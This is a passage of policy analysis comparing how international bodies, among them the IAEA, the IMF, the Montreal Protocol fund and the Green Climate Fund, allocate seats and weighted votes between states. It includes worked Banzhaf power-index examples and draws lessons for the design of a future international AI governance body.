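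South Africa's case shows that non-nuclear states can also influence who counts as advanced. In 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review South Africa's designation because of apartheid (IAEA, *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1976). South Africa replied that the statute allowed only two considerations, technical advancement and location (IAEA, *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa*, 1976). The following June, the Board designated Egypt as Africa's most advanced member instead.

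South Africa's removal from its designated seat was hard to justify on technical grounds. The country had operated a pilot uranium enrichment plant since 1977, and by the early 1980s it was mining about 6,000 tonnes of uranium a year, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1985). The criterion's vagueness usually protects the states already at the top, but in this case it let a majority remove one of them. Losing the seat did not make South Africa more cooperative, since the pilot plant was still not under inspection in 1985. South Africa regained a designated seat after apartheid.

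Some states cannot compete for an elected seat because they belong to no regional group, and each group decides whom to admit. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried for three decades to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat anyway. Other members feared the contest would disrupt the General Conference, and after negotiations on the conference floor, the Far East group admitted Kazakhstan. Mayhew counts 12 members that still have no group.

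### Why the 1999 amendment has not taken effect

In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 members. It can take effect only when two thirds of all IAEA members have accepted it. By June 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists two further acceptances since then, by Niger and Senegal. At two acceptances a year, reaching 120 would take another 25 years, and the required number rises as new states join the agency.

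The second condition is that the Board must adopt a list assigning every member to an area, and 90 percent of those voting at the General Conference must confirm it. Arab states did not want Israel placed in the Middle East and South Asia area, and the high threshold helped to reassure them. It also lets slightly more than a tenth of the voters block the whole enlargement. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

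Mayhew finds that developing countries have mostly pressed for enlargement while developed countries resisted it. Acceptances of the amendment do not fully follow this pattern. Five designated members, including the United States, Russia and China, have not accepted it, but all 27 EU members have, compared with only ten African states. Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria, which sponsored the original 1977 proposal for more elected seats, have not accepted it either.

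One possible reason is that the final text gives them less than they asked for. It adds five designated seats and only three elected ones, so the elected share of the Board would fall from 63 to 58 percent. Some of the new designated seats would go to developing regions, but probably to their most advanced states.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members more rigidly. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament.

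No state can move up under this rule. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, has not joined the treaty but has obtained some of the benefits of the upper class. It has held a designated seat on the IAEA Board since 1957, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their ban on trade with states that do not accept full inspections.

Non-nuclear states had their greatest leverage while the nuclear powers still needed their signatures. They insisted on the clause about peaceful technology, and in 1968 they held their own conference, which called for a Board more representative of developing countries. Two years later the General Conference voted to enlarge the Board from 25 to 34 members, raising elected seats from 12 to 22 and cutting designated seats from 13 to 12. The Soviet Union opposed the plan and lost by 54 votes to 9. But the United States supported the plan,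 so the vote doesn't show what non-nuclear states could have won against both superpowers.

The promise of peaceful technology has produced real benefits through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training and equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. A state can apply without holding a Board seat or even belonging to the NPT. Pakistan has received help although it built nuclear weapons, so the programme is only loosely a reward for restraint.

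Recipients have limited control over the amount of technical assistance available, because it depends largely on voluntary contributions. South Africa stopped contributing in 1979, two years after losing its Board seat. In 1988, the working group on Board seats agreed to open the committees on technical assistance and the budget to states outside the Board, which gave non-nuclear states a better view of the spending. According to Mayhew, this was the group's only concrete result.

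Disarmament is the other half of the bargain, and the treaty's members review progress on it at a conference about every five years. The non-nuclear states' best opportunity to press for it came in 1995, when the treaty was due to expire unless its members extended it. The non-nuclear states agreed to make the treaty permanent in exchange for a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The nuclear powers accepted thirteen steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a longer action plan in 2010, which included a planned conference on the Middle East.

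The nuclear powers kept few of these promises in full. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. In 2002 the United States withdrew from a missile defence treaty it had promised to preserve under the thirteen steps. The Middle East conference did not take place as planned. Non-nuclear states had influenced the agenda and the wording, but after 1995 they could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse.

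### The 2026 review conference

The latest NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, as had the previous two. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. But other states defeated an American attempt to delete support for the test ban treaty.

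Non-nuclear states also wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to answer questions about their arsenals. Earlier drafts required the five to present national reports for interactive discussion in every review cycle. Elbahtimy (2026), who observed the final day, writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the last draft limited this to the next cycle and to a "private plenary".

Even the weaker version failed, because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons and Iran refused to accept it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward. He then asked for agreement on at least improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

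Iran's refusal shows that a non-nuclear state can block a draft as effectively as a nuclear one, but a veto is worth less to states that want change than to states content with existing practice. The other non-nuclear states lost the little they had won in the draft, including the new reporting duty, while the nuclear powers could carry on as before.

### Air transport, Antarctic research and industrial importance

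Three other international regimes sort states by capability, each in a different way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 governs activity in Antarctica. The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets labour standards, and its Governing Body also has seats for workers and employers.

| Body | What the upper tier gets | Who applies the criterion | A state that moved up |
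|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Council | 11 of 36 seats, for states of chief importance in air transport | All members, by ballot every three years | China, 2004 |
| Antarctic Treaty | A part in decisions, for states doing substantial research there | The states already in the upper tier | China, 1985 |
| ILO Governing Body | 10 of 28 government seats, for states of chief industrial importance | The Governing Body, with an appeal to the full conference | India, 1922 |

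China's move between groups of seats on the ICAO Council changed little, because it already had a seat in the group for states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and every Council member has one vote. But the whole ICAO membership elects the Council, so an important state can lose its seat. Russia failed to win re-election in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, although it was still a major aviation country.

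Promotion matters much more under the Antarctic Treaty. The consultative parties, who form the upper tier, decide by consensus, so a new member gains the power to block decisions. China used that power in 2022 to stop special protection for emperor penguins. To be promoted, a state must show substantial research activity in Antarctica, such as setting up a research station or sending a scientific expedition. This gives states a clear path, which India and Brazil followed in 1983. However, the existing consultative parties must agree to each promotion. In 2024 they failed to agree on Canada and Belarus, while divided over the war in Ukraine.

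In 1919 the organisers of the first labour conference left India off the list of leading industrial states. India appealed successfully to the Council of the League of Nations and gained a reserved seat at the ILO, which it held without standing for election. The ILO's members voted in 1986 to abolish the reserved seats, but the amendment needs ratification by at least five of the ten states that hold them. Nearly four decades later, it still lacked enough of those ratifications.

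Of these arrangements, ICAO's regular ballot gives members the best chance to correct who sits in the upper tier, while states gain the most from reaching that tier under the Antarctic Treaty. An AI body could publish a path to promotion and also have all members vote on the upper tier, but the states already there would have to accept that they might lose their seats.

### Voting without dangerous information

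Nuclear governance also ranks states by the information they may see. Showing a warhead design to every IAEA member would spread the knowledge that inspections are meant to contain. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and 2004, specialists from nuclear-weapon states examined its warhead drawings, which then went to the United States under seal.

Board members can often vote sensibly without such details. They need to know whether a state has hidden nuclear material, and the agency's staff can tell them without explaining how to build a bomb. Elected and designated members receive the same reports from the Director General. The Board sometimes makes these reports public, as it did with one on Iran in June 2026 (IAEA 2026).

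The run-up to the Iraq war shows how much independent staff can help. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly proving Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries. This allowed governments without large intelligence services to judge a claim that the United States and Britain had relied on. The two countries failed to win enough support for a new resolution authorising force, but they invaded anyway. Better information improved the other members' judgement without giving them control over the outcome.

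This system works less well when inspectors cannot get in. By June 2026 the Director General had reported that the agency could not reach a conclusion about Iran, according to the Board's resolution in IAEA (2026). States with their own satellites and spies probably knew more than the rest. The ten abstentions may equally reflect uncertainty or political caution.

Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, which raises the question of how to inspect fuel that spends months at sea. Rauf (2024), a former IAEA official, writes in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* that states with such programmes want to negotiate privately with the agency's staff and go to the Board only with a finished arrangement. Other members want open technical discussions first. Rauf also doubts that the staff have the necessary experience. If he is right, Board members will have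 to vote on a complicated text without reliable advice or much time to question it.

He adds that several ambassadors once faced threats to their careers over a Board vote on an inspection agreement. This is one insider's recollection, and he gives no names, but it suggests that even well-informed Board members cannot always vote freely.

An AI body could similarly share conclusions while withholding details. Its staff could tell members that a model helps users make a biological weapon without revealing the prompts that proved it. Secrecy about software flaws would do more harm, however, because the people defending hospitals and power grids need the details to fix those flaws. A state outside the upper tier would then lose protection as well as influence over decisions.

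### How an AI criterion would age

Computing power has the advantage of being measurable as a criterion for reserved seats. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But a fixed threshold for seats would soon be out of date, because more states would reach it as chips became cheaper, and better training methods would let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

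It is also unclear whose computing power should count. The American-built data centre planned in Kazakhstan, for example, could count towards Kazakhstan's total or that of the United States. Counting chips by location would favour states with land and electricity, while counting them by ownership would return most of the seats to the United States and China.

Model capability is closer to what a safety body cares about, but it is harder to rank states by it. Tests become too easy within months, and developers decide which models to show. A state could lose its seat because a foreign company bought its leading laboratory. Published weights also complicate the ranking, because any state can download a capable model without being able to build its successor.

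A relative criterion, such as the IAEA's ten "most advanced" members, would avoid the need for a threshold. The IAEA's criterion has lasted since 1957 partly because it is vague. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and was still a designated member in 2025–26. In the 1980s, Spain proposed designating states by their nuclear generating capacity, on which Germany would now score zero, but the plan never won enough support.

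If the list were limited to ten states in AI, small changes in the formula would decide who got in, because the dozen states behind the United States and China are closely ranked. Eight of the ten members would be non-frontier states. They would gain a permanent place in the negotiations and have good reason to resist any later change that might take away their seats.

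## Weighted votes and blocking minorities

A designated member of the IAEA Board has one vote, like every other member. International lenders, by contrast, usually give more votes to members that pay in more. A state with 5 percent of the votes often does not have 5 percent of the power, even under the formal rules. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) gives the example of a committee whose three members hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes. Any two of them make a majority, so the smallest member is exactly as powerful as the others.

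A state can also have votes but no power. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2025) gives the example of Luxembourg in the early years of what is now the EU. From 1958 to 1972, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Proposals from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five states' votes always added up to an even number, so they either reached 12 without Luxembourg or fell at least two short, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

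### The Banzhaf index, with a worked example

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote would be decisive. A coalition is any set of members that vote yes, and it wins if their votes reach the threshold. A member of a winning coalition is decisive if the coalition would lose without it. The normalised index is a member's number of decisive positions divided by the total for all members:

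βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Here ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions in which member i is decisive, and n is the number of members. The indices of all members add up to 1.

Suppose members A, B, C and D have 50, 26, 20 and 4 votes. The table lists every coalition that wins at a threshold of 51, 67 or 85, with its decisive members. All other coalitions have 50 votes or fewer, so they lose at all three thresholds.

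| Coalition | Votes | Decisive at 51 | Decisive at 67 | Decisive at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 76 | A, B | A, B | Loses |
| A, C | 70 | A, C | A, C | Loses |
| A, D | 54 | A, D | Loses | Loses |
| A, B, C | 96 | A | A | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80 | A | A, B | Loses |
| A, C, D | 74 | A | A, C | Loses |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A | A | A, B, C |

At 51 there are ten decisive positions, and A has seven of them. Counting the other columns in the same way gives these indices:

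| Threshold | A (50 votes) | B (26 votes) | C (20 votes) | D (4 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 67 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 85 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

At the lowest threshold, D is as powerful as B despite having less than a sixth of B's votes, but it is powerless at the other two. The indices of B and C rise with each threshold, but only part of that rise reflects a greater chance of being decisive. The other three members can vote in eight different ways, and B is decisive in one of these at a threshold of 51 and in two at both 67 and 85. B's index still rises between 67 and 85 because A goes from being decisive in six of eight cases to two. The members share power more equally at 85, but they have less of it in total because only two coalitions can pass anything.

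The index's main limit is that it treats all coalitions as equally likely, as if every member voted by tossing a coin, whereas real states have allies and rivals. If B always voted with A, the two would decide every vote at a threshold of 51 or 67, and C's vote would never change the outcome, whatever its index. The index also leaves out who writes the proposals and what members offer each other for their votes.

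Other indices can give very different results. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one at a time, across every possible order. Petróczy compares it with the Banzhaf index for a body in which one member has 20 percent of the votes and 200 equal members share the rest. With a threshold of half the votes, the large member's index is about 98 percent under Banzhaf and 25 percent under Shapley–Shubik. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for such bodies, citing earlier work by the economist Dennis Leech, who found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's real influence. But a gap that wide is a good reason to treat any single figure with caution.

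### Quotas and votes in the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in economic distress and is the best-studied body with weighted votes. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which sets how much the member pays in, guides how much it can borrow and determines most of its votes. The IMF expresses quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset whose value depends on five major currencies. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member.

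A formula from 2008 guides the size of the quotas:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable in the IMF's quota formula is the member's share of the world total, and the IMF rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Openness covers payments to and from other countries, and variability covers fluctuations in receipts and capital flows. The exponent slightly narrows the gap between large and small members. GDP is weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Developing countries had long wanted purchasing power parity included, as the IMF noted at the time, so on this point they influenced the rules. But the formula is only a guide, and actual quotas still differ considerably from its results.

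Basic votes at the IMF were meant to protect small states. Their number stayed fixed while quotas grew, so their share of all votes fell from 11.3 to 2.1 percent, according to G-24 (2023), a paper from the main group of developing countries at the Fund. The 2008 reform increased them and protected their share, which is now 5.5 percent. Tuvalu has more than 1,400 basic votes and only about 25 from its quota, but the United States still has over 500 times as many votes in total.

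The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes in the IMF, Japan and China about 6 percent each, Germany just over 5, and Britain and France about 4 each. Emerging and developing economies, including China, produce 60 percent of world output but hold only 40 percent of the votes, according to Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*.

The value of these shares depends on the threshold. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, so the rich countries can pass them without support from the rest. Some financial decisions need 70 percent, and changes to quotas need 85 percent. Any group with more than 15 percent can block a change to quotas, and the United States is the only member that can do so alone. Amending the IMF's charter also requires the approval of three fifths of the members, so 77 of the smallest states could stop an amendment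 despite having very few votes.

Emerging and developing economies other than China have about 34 percent of the votes, which is enough to block at either of the higher thresholds. But they would have to vote together, and there are about 150 of them with very different interests. BRICS, a group of ten emerging economies that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, is better organised and has about 17 percent. Without China it would have about 11 percent and no veto. According to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026), BRICS finance ministers and central bank governors called in September 2026 for a stronger voice for emerging economies, but a blocking minority cannot give them one.

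### Power-index studies of the IMF

Most studies find that the United States has more power than its share of the votes when the threshold is half. Leech studied the IMF's rules and concluded that the 85 percent requirement severely limits the organisation's ability to make decisions. According to Petróczy's review of this work, the power index for the United States falls steeply as the threshold rises. An American negotiator who insists on 85 percent therefore gains a veto but makes it much harder to pass anything the United States wants.

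Kurz was the first to calculate exact indices for the Board of Governors, the IMF's highest body, where every member has a governor who casts its votes. At 85 percent, the Banzhaf indices of the United States and Japan were almost the same, although the United States had a veto and Japan did not. Much as in the worked example, when members vote at random, the few coalitions that reach 85 percent usually do so only narrowly, so losing Japan would also put most of them below the threshold.

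Kurz also counted the winning coalitions at 85 percent. By that count, if each of the 188 members at the time had voted by coin toss, a proposal would have passed about once in 87,000 attempts. In practice, the IMF's governors do approve quota increases, because members negotiate until nearly everyone agrees. Support then goes well past 85 percent, so a Japanese vote against the increase would not block it, but an American one still would. The index therefore greatly understates the difference between American and Japanese power over the most important decisions.

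In a 2008 study that Petróczy summarises, Aleskerov and colleagues tried to account for alliances by assuming that states prefer to join coalitions with neighbours and partners. At high thresholds, the group of countries led by the Netherlands then scored as more powerful than the United States. This result is hard to reconcile with the American veto, and it suggests that more realistic assumptions do not always make an index a better guide to influence.

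Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index for every threshold from 50 to 87 percent and found that members' shares of power come closest to their shares of votes at 58 or 59 percent. At that level the United States would lose its veto over quotas, so it has no reason to agree. The finding is still useful to states with few votes, which often focus more on their shares than on the threshold when they bargain. A state can even gain power while losing voting weight. When the IMF amended its charter in the 1970s, 38 countries were due to lose voting weight but gain power by the Banzhaf index, according to a 1980 study by Dreyer and Schotter.

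### One director for many states

The Board of Governors normally meets once a year. An Executive Board of 25 directors handles daily business, including loans, and usually meets several times a week. The largest members, such as the United States, Japan and China, each elect their own director. Most others belong to constituencies, which are groups of countries that elect one director. That director must cast all the group's votes together, even when its members disagree.

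Suppose four states in a constituency have 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 percent of the IMF's votes. The first has just over half of the group's 3.9 percent. If the group decides by majority, the first state can direct nearly twice its own votes, and the other three have no power. In practice, directors consult their groups, and some constituencies rotate the post. But the example helps explain why *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF*, by Dennis Leech and Robert Leech, finds that constituencies give disproportionately large power to some smaller European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands.

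That study models each constituency as a small parliament, but few constituencies work that way. The Executive Board also rarely takes formal votes, and directors usually talk until they reach consensus. A director's knowledge, staff and speaking time may therefore matter more than the votes the director casts, and so may the United States' informal influence over lending.

The best argument for the additional African chair on the IMF's board is that it lets directors spend more time on each country and gives the region a third speaker in discussions. For years, 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa shared two directors, as Bretton Woods Project (2020), a group that monitors the IMF, pointed out. A third director took office in November 2024, reducing the average from 23 countries per director to about 15.

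The new chair did not increase the region's combined share of votes, which is now divided among three directors. Agreement was easier because the Board grew and nobody had to give up a place, as with China's designated seat at the IAEA in 1984. There is little evidence so far on whether the additional chair has changed loan terms or policies.

### The 2010 reform and the next realignment

In 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that moved votes towards large emerging economies. It doubled total quotas to SDR 477 billion and protected the shares of the poorest members, according to the IMF. China's share of the votes rose from just under 4 percent to about 6, and India's from 2.3 to 2.6. The US share fell from 16.7 to 16.5 percent, still enough for a veto.

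The reform took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress withheld its approval for five years, even though the US government had negotiated and supported the deal. A member with a veto can therefore delay an agreement for years through its domestic politics, without voting against it.

It is less clear how much power the new votes carried. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) models the Executive Board choosing the IMF's head, the Managing Director, from three candidates by a single round of voting, a single round followed by a runoff, or pairwise contests. Emerging economies gained power under all three methods. Kurz found that American dominance had increased, but that comparison used the votes of February 2016, when many members had not yet paid for their new quotas. The 2019 study is the better guide to the reform's lasting effect, though the Board aims to choose the Managing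 Director by consensus and may never hold such a vote.

The most recent quota review, the sixteenth, ended in December 2023 with a 50 percent increase for every member, which leaves their shares unchanged. Members were supposed to consent by November 2024, but the United States still had not done so by April 2026, according to Bretton Woods Project (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, the Managing Director, was optimistic that month that Congress would approve the increase within the year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). In mid-October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still working to secure approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

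Developing countries did get realignment onto the agenda. In 2023 the governors asked for possible approaches by June 2025, including a new formula. The IMF's main ministerial committee later postponed the task to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles (Bretton Woods Project, 2025). The resulting *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (IMF, 2026) contain no new formula and no numbers. Under these principles, quotas should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protect the poorest members and avoid "excessive change" for any member in a single review. The principles also make the Board of 2025 the baseline for future changes, which should help secure the third African chair.

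The seventeenth review is due to end in 2028. Bessent has accepted that any realignment should follow economic weight and a new formula, but Nordquist and Christoph (2024) note that the United States and Japan are reluctant to increase China's role substantially. If votes followed GDP alone, measured with the current formula's blend, the United States and China would probably each have more than 15 percent, and China would gain a veto. Matching votes to output could therefore strengthen the two largest economies at the expense of nearly everyone else. Small states have reason to care more about basic votes and guaranteed minimum shares. In October 2026 the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while developing countries in the G-24 wanted protection for small members, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026).

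### How China divided the votes in its own bank

While Congress was holding up the 2010 IMF reform, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The bank opened in January 2016, a month after Congress approved the reform. The rival bank may have helped change minds in Washington, but the timing alone is weak evidence of this, and the reform passed as part of a large budget law.

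The AIIB's voting rules closely resemble those of the IMF. Most votes depend on how much capital a member subscribes. The founding agreement divides 12 percent of all votes equally among the members, more than twice the proportion at the IMF, and gives each founding member 600 extra votes. China has a little over 26 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as electing the president, raising more capital or amending the agreement, require the support of two thirds of the members, holding three quarters of the votes. China can therefore block any of them alone, by about as narrow a margin as the United States can at the IMF. Just over a third of the members can also block them, however few votes they have.

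When the founding members signed the agreement in 2015, Chinese officials suggested that new members might dilute China's veto. Membership has since roughly doubled, but China still has its veto.

Many states accepted these terms. Britain joined with about 3 percent of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1 percent, according to Forethought, although the United States stayed out and had criticised Britain's decision. Both governments already belonged to other banks with weighted votes. Their firms could hope for contracts, and the governments gave up little control over anything they had previously decided themselves.

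China accepted an equal vote in WAICO, whose Council cannot allocate the Chinese government's resources, but kept a veto in a bank that lends out capital China has paid in. China seems to choose voting rules based on what other members could do with their votes. If so, a frontier state might accept an equal vote in an AI body that only coordinates training and standards, but demand a veto in one that could delay the release of a model.

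Weighted votes would also be harder to justify in such a body. Forethought cautions that states may accept them only in lending institutions, or where members make large financial contributions. A bank can weight its members' votes by the money they put at risk. If a body that regulates AI weighted votes by capability, the states with the most dangerous systems would have the strongest claim to extra votes, and the formula would give no weight to other states' exposure to those systems.

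## Separate majorities for developed and developing states

Requiring separate majorities is another way to protect a body's poorer members. If developed and developing states vote in separate chambers, the developing states can block a decision that most of them oppose, however much money developed states contribute. A single government cannot block a decision, as it could under consensus. According to Forethought, the UN's trade and development conference, founded in 1964, was the first organisation to build political blocs into its voting. Several environmental funds and the body that governs deep-sea mining have since adopted versions of the idea.

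### How the Multilateral Fund votes

The 1987 Montreal Protocol commits its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to close the factories that make these chemicals, convert the factories that use them and train technicians. An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs the fund. Each group picks its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year.

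Under UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*, the members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of those voting in each group. When all 14 vote, it must get at least ten votes, including at least four from each group.

| Developed members in favour | Developing members in favour | Total | Result |
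|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails: too few developing members |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | Passes |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails: too few developed members |

At full attendance, the group majorities change the result only in the first and last rows. The two-thirds rule alone lets any five members block a proposal. The group majorities also let four members block it if all four belong to the same group. Most of the developing countries' protection therefore comes from holding half the seats in a committee that needs two thirds to act. If they held only four of the 14 seats, the ten developed members could reach two thirds alone, and only the group majority requirement would stop them.

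The group majorities matter more when members are absent. If five developing members missed a meeting, the seven developed members would hold more than two thirds of the nine remaining votes, but they would still need the votes of both developing members present.

By most accounts, the committee has always decided by consensus, without a formal vote. The rule can still affect negotiations, because donors know they would lose a vote if four developing members held out. Deciding by consensus also leaves no record of defeated proposals. UNEP's *Executive Committee* says the rule ensures that neither donors nor recipients dominate the fund, but this describes the rule's design and is not evidence of how it has worked.

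The veto is valuable because the committee decides which kinds of project qualify for money, approves the larger projects and nominates the fund's chief officer. The fund also pays developing members' travel costs, so they do not need a donor to attend, whereas poor states may need one to attend the UN's AI Dialogue.

### What developing countries won under the ozone treaty

The original protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but set up no fund to help them. China and India did not join. They used only small amounts of the chemicals at the time, but their use was growing quickly and could eventually have cancelled out other countries' cuts.

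In the spring of 1990 the United States opposed creating a new fund, but it changed its position in June, shortly before the parties met in London. Such a reversal is good evidence of influence, although European governments, members of Congress and American chemical companies had pressed for it too. The parties gave the fund $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

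Developing countries also won changes to the treaty itself in London. The amended text states that their ability to comply depends on the money and technology they receive. A country that has not received enough can report this, and the other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the case. India had wanted guaranteed access to the substitute technologies but obtained only a promise of fair and favourable terms.

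The London meeting also changed how the parties tighten existing controls. The 1987 text required the support of two thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. This form of weighted voting favoured rich countries, which were the heaviest users. The parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries. Because such decisions bind every party without further ratification, the change gave developing countries a veto over obligations that would otherwise have applied to them automatically.

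The fund has kept growing. Donors agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026, about four times the first three-year budget, not adjusted for inflation. Some of this growth came about because donors also wanted the ozone layer to recover. China and India had already obtained the most important concessions before the committee first met, by staying outside the treaty. The voting rules then helped developing countries keep those concessions.

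### Contributions as the second majority

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) combines separate majorities with weighted votes. It finances projects under six environmental conventions, according to EIA UK (2025), a campaign group. When the GEF began in 1991, the World Bank largely controlled it. Developing countries wanted one vote per state, while donors wanted votes weighted by contributions. Under a compromise reached in 1994, a formal vote in the GEF's Council needs the support of 60 percent of the participating countries and of countries that have provided 60 percent of all contributions. Developing countries hold 16 of the Council's 32 seats, developed countries 14, and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union two.

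Suppose such a facility has 180 participants, 30 of them donors. A proposal needs the support of 108 countries, so even a united group of donors must win over 78 of the other 150. Recipients as a whole therefore have roughly the same veto as in the Multilateral Fund. The donors' veto works differently, because a few large contributors that have together provided more than 40 percent of the money can block a proposal even when most other donors support it.

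The Council has also relied on consensus, so its policies are better evidence of each side's influence than its votes. In 2002 the GEF made land degradation one of its funding areas, which African countries had sought for years. In 2005 it adopted a formula that allocated money partly by countries' performance. The United States had pressed for the formula during talks on donors' contributions, and many developing countries had resisted it. Two cases are too few to show which side usually wins, but the second suggests that a formal veto gives limited protection when a large donor can withhold its next payment.

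Developing countries have a second way to influence the ozone fund, through the treaty's parties, which is weaker at the GEF. EIA UK notes that the parties to the Montreal Protocol decide the Multilateral Fund's overall priorities, whereas the six conventions give the GEF only broad guidance. A developing country that loses an argument in the ozone fund's committee can raise it again at the treaty's yearly meeting, where developing countries as a group can also veto new controls.

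### Four votes in the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Its Board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones. Until 2019 the Board could act only by consensus, so any member could block a decision, and Devex reports that this had caused gridlock. The Global Fund, which finances the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, also divides its board into donor and implementer groups, but these include companies and charities as well as governments.

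*Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019) describes how the Green Climate Fund's Board changed its voting rule. In 2014, donors proposed that votes should depend on contributions, and developing countries refused. Several donors later made new contributions conditional on the Board adopting a voting procedure. The Board's two co-chairs suggested requiring two thirds of all members and two thirds of each group, developed and developing countries. The United States wanted 75 percent overall, while Egypt wanted any three members of a group to be able to block a decision.

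Eight members negotiated a rule that a proposal passes if four fifths of those voting support it, unless four or more members of either group vote against it. If all 24 members vote, a proposal needs 20 votes, so any five opponents can block it, as can four from the same group. A third of either group can therefore block a proposal, compared with more than half in the ozone committee.

Developing members also kept some decisions from going to a vote. The Board still needs consensus to exclude particular developing countries from any kind of finance, to let donors restrict their money to certain regions or sectors, or to change the voting procedure. The donors got the voting procedure they had demanded, but its threshold and exceptions make it hard to use against recipients. Voting could not solve all of the fund's problems. By 2019 the fund had paid out only a tenth of the money it had approved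 in its first four years, according to analysis cited in Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*.

The Board's summer 2026 meeting in Tajikistan offers clearer evidence of influence over content. The fund's staff had drafted arrangements for raising money for 2028 to 2031, with an annex that would have widened the range of contributors, introduced guarantees in place of some cash and relaxed limits on loans. Developing members objected that these changes would weaken rich countries' duty to pay and let new funders steer the money. *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the final decision dropped the annex. France's member listed the points he had given up, and Switzerland's called the result "weak".

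Developing members won that argument, but they could not make anyone contribute. Britain had told the fund earlier in the year that it would halve its current pledge. The United States had cancelled about $4 billion in pledges in February 2025, according to Argus Media. In January 2026 it left the fund and gave up its Board seat, as the Green Climate Fund (2026) confirmed.

### Chambers in the International Seabed Authority

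The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Its founding treaty, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, treats the minerals there as the common heritage of humankind. Developing countries won generous terms in the treaty, including a mining company called the Enterprise, which the authority would run for the benefit of all members.

The United States refused to sign the treaty, and most other industrial states did not ratify it. By late 1993 enough states had ratified it for it to enter into force a year later, but nearly all were developing countries. They would have had an authority whose members could not mine the seabed or easily pay for its work. They accepted a second treaty, the *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994), which rewrote the terms.

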